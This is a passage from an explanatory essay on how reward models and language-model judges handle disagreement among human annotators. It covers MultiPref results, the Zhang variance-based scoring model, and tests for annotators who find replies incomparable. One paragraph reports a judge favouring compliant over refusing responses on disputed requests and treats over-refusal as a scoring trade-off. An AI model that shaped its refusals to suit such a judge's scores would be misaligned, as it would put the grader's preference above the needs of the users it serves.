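The models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every vote lowered their overall confidence but didn't help them identify which new pairs people would disagree on. When the researchers used small score differences to predict disagreement, the predictions were slightly worse than chance.

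Language models used as judges have a similar problem. One judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When one response complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A company that chooses to refuse whenever some users would object will therefore get lower scores from this judge.

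Zhang and colleagues instead predict a mean and a variance for each response's score. They count a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, and a difference of more than 1.5 in either direction as a strong preference. Suppose two responses have the same mean and their scores vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts a tie 92% of the time. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts a tie only 19% of the time and a strong preference 48% of the time, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give a score difference of zero in both cases.

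On MultiPref, this model predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary one and detected disagreement better. Given one strongly disputed pair and one agreed pair, it would identify the disputed one about 62% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected by chance.

A wide range of scores shows that a group is divided, though each annotator may have a clear preference. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* also argues that intervals of value can't represent parity, so a wider range might not correctly describe even one annotator's judgment.

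Suppose ten people must choose between the two replies to the grieving woman. The vote will be 5–5 if five always put kindness first and five always put honesty first, but that is also the expected vote if all ten find the replies incomparable and pick at random. A tie button would probably separate these two groups, but it wouldn't separate people who find the replies incomparable from people who are indifferent. According to Raheja and Pochhi, pairwise choices alone can't reveal the different types of annotators even when everyone has clear preferences. Researchers would need rankings of at least three responses.

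Asking the same people again could also help, because those who picked at random would change about half of their answers. But like swapping the order of the responses, this check would miss undecided annotators who followed NVIDIA's rule, since they would pick the shorter reply both times.
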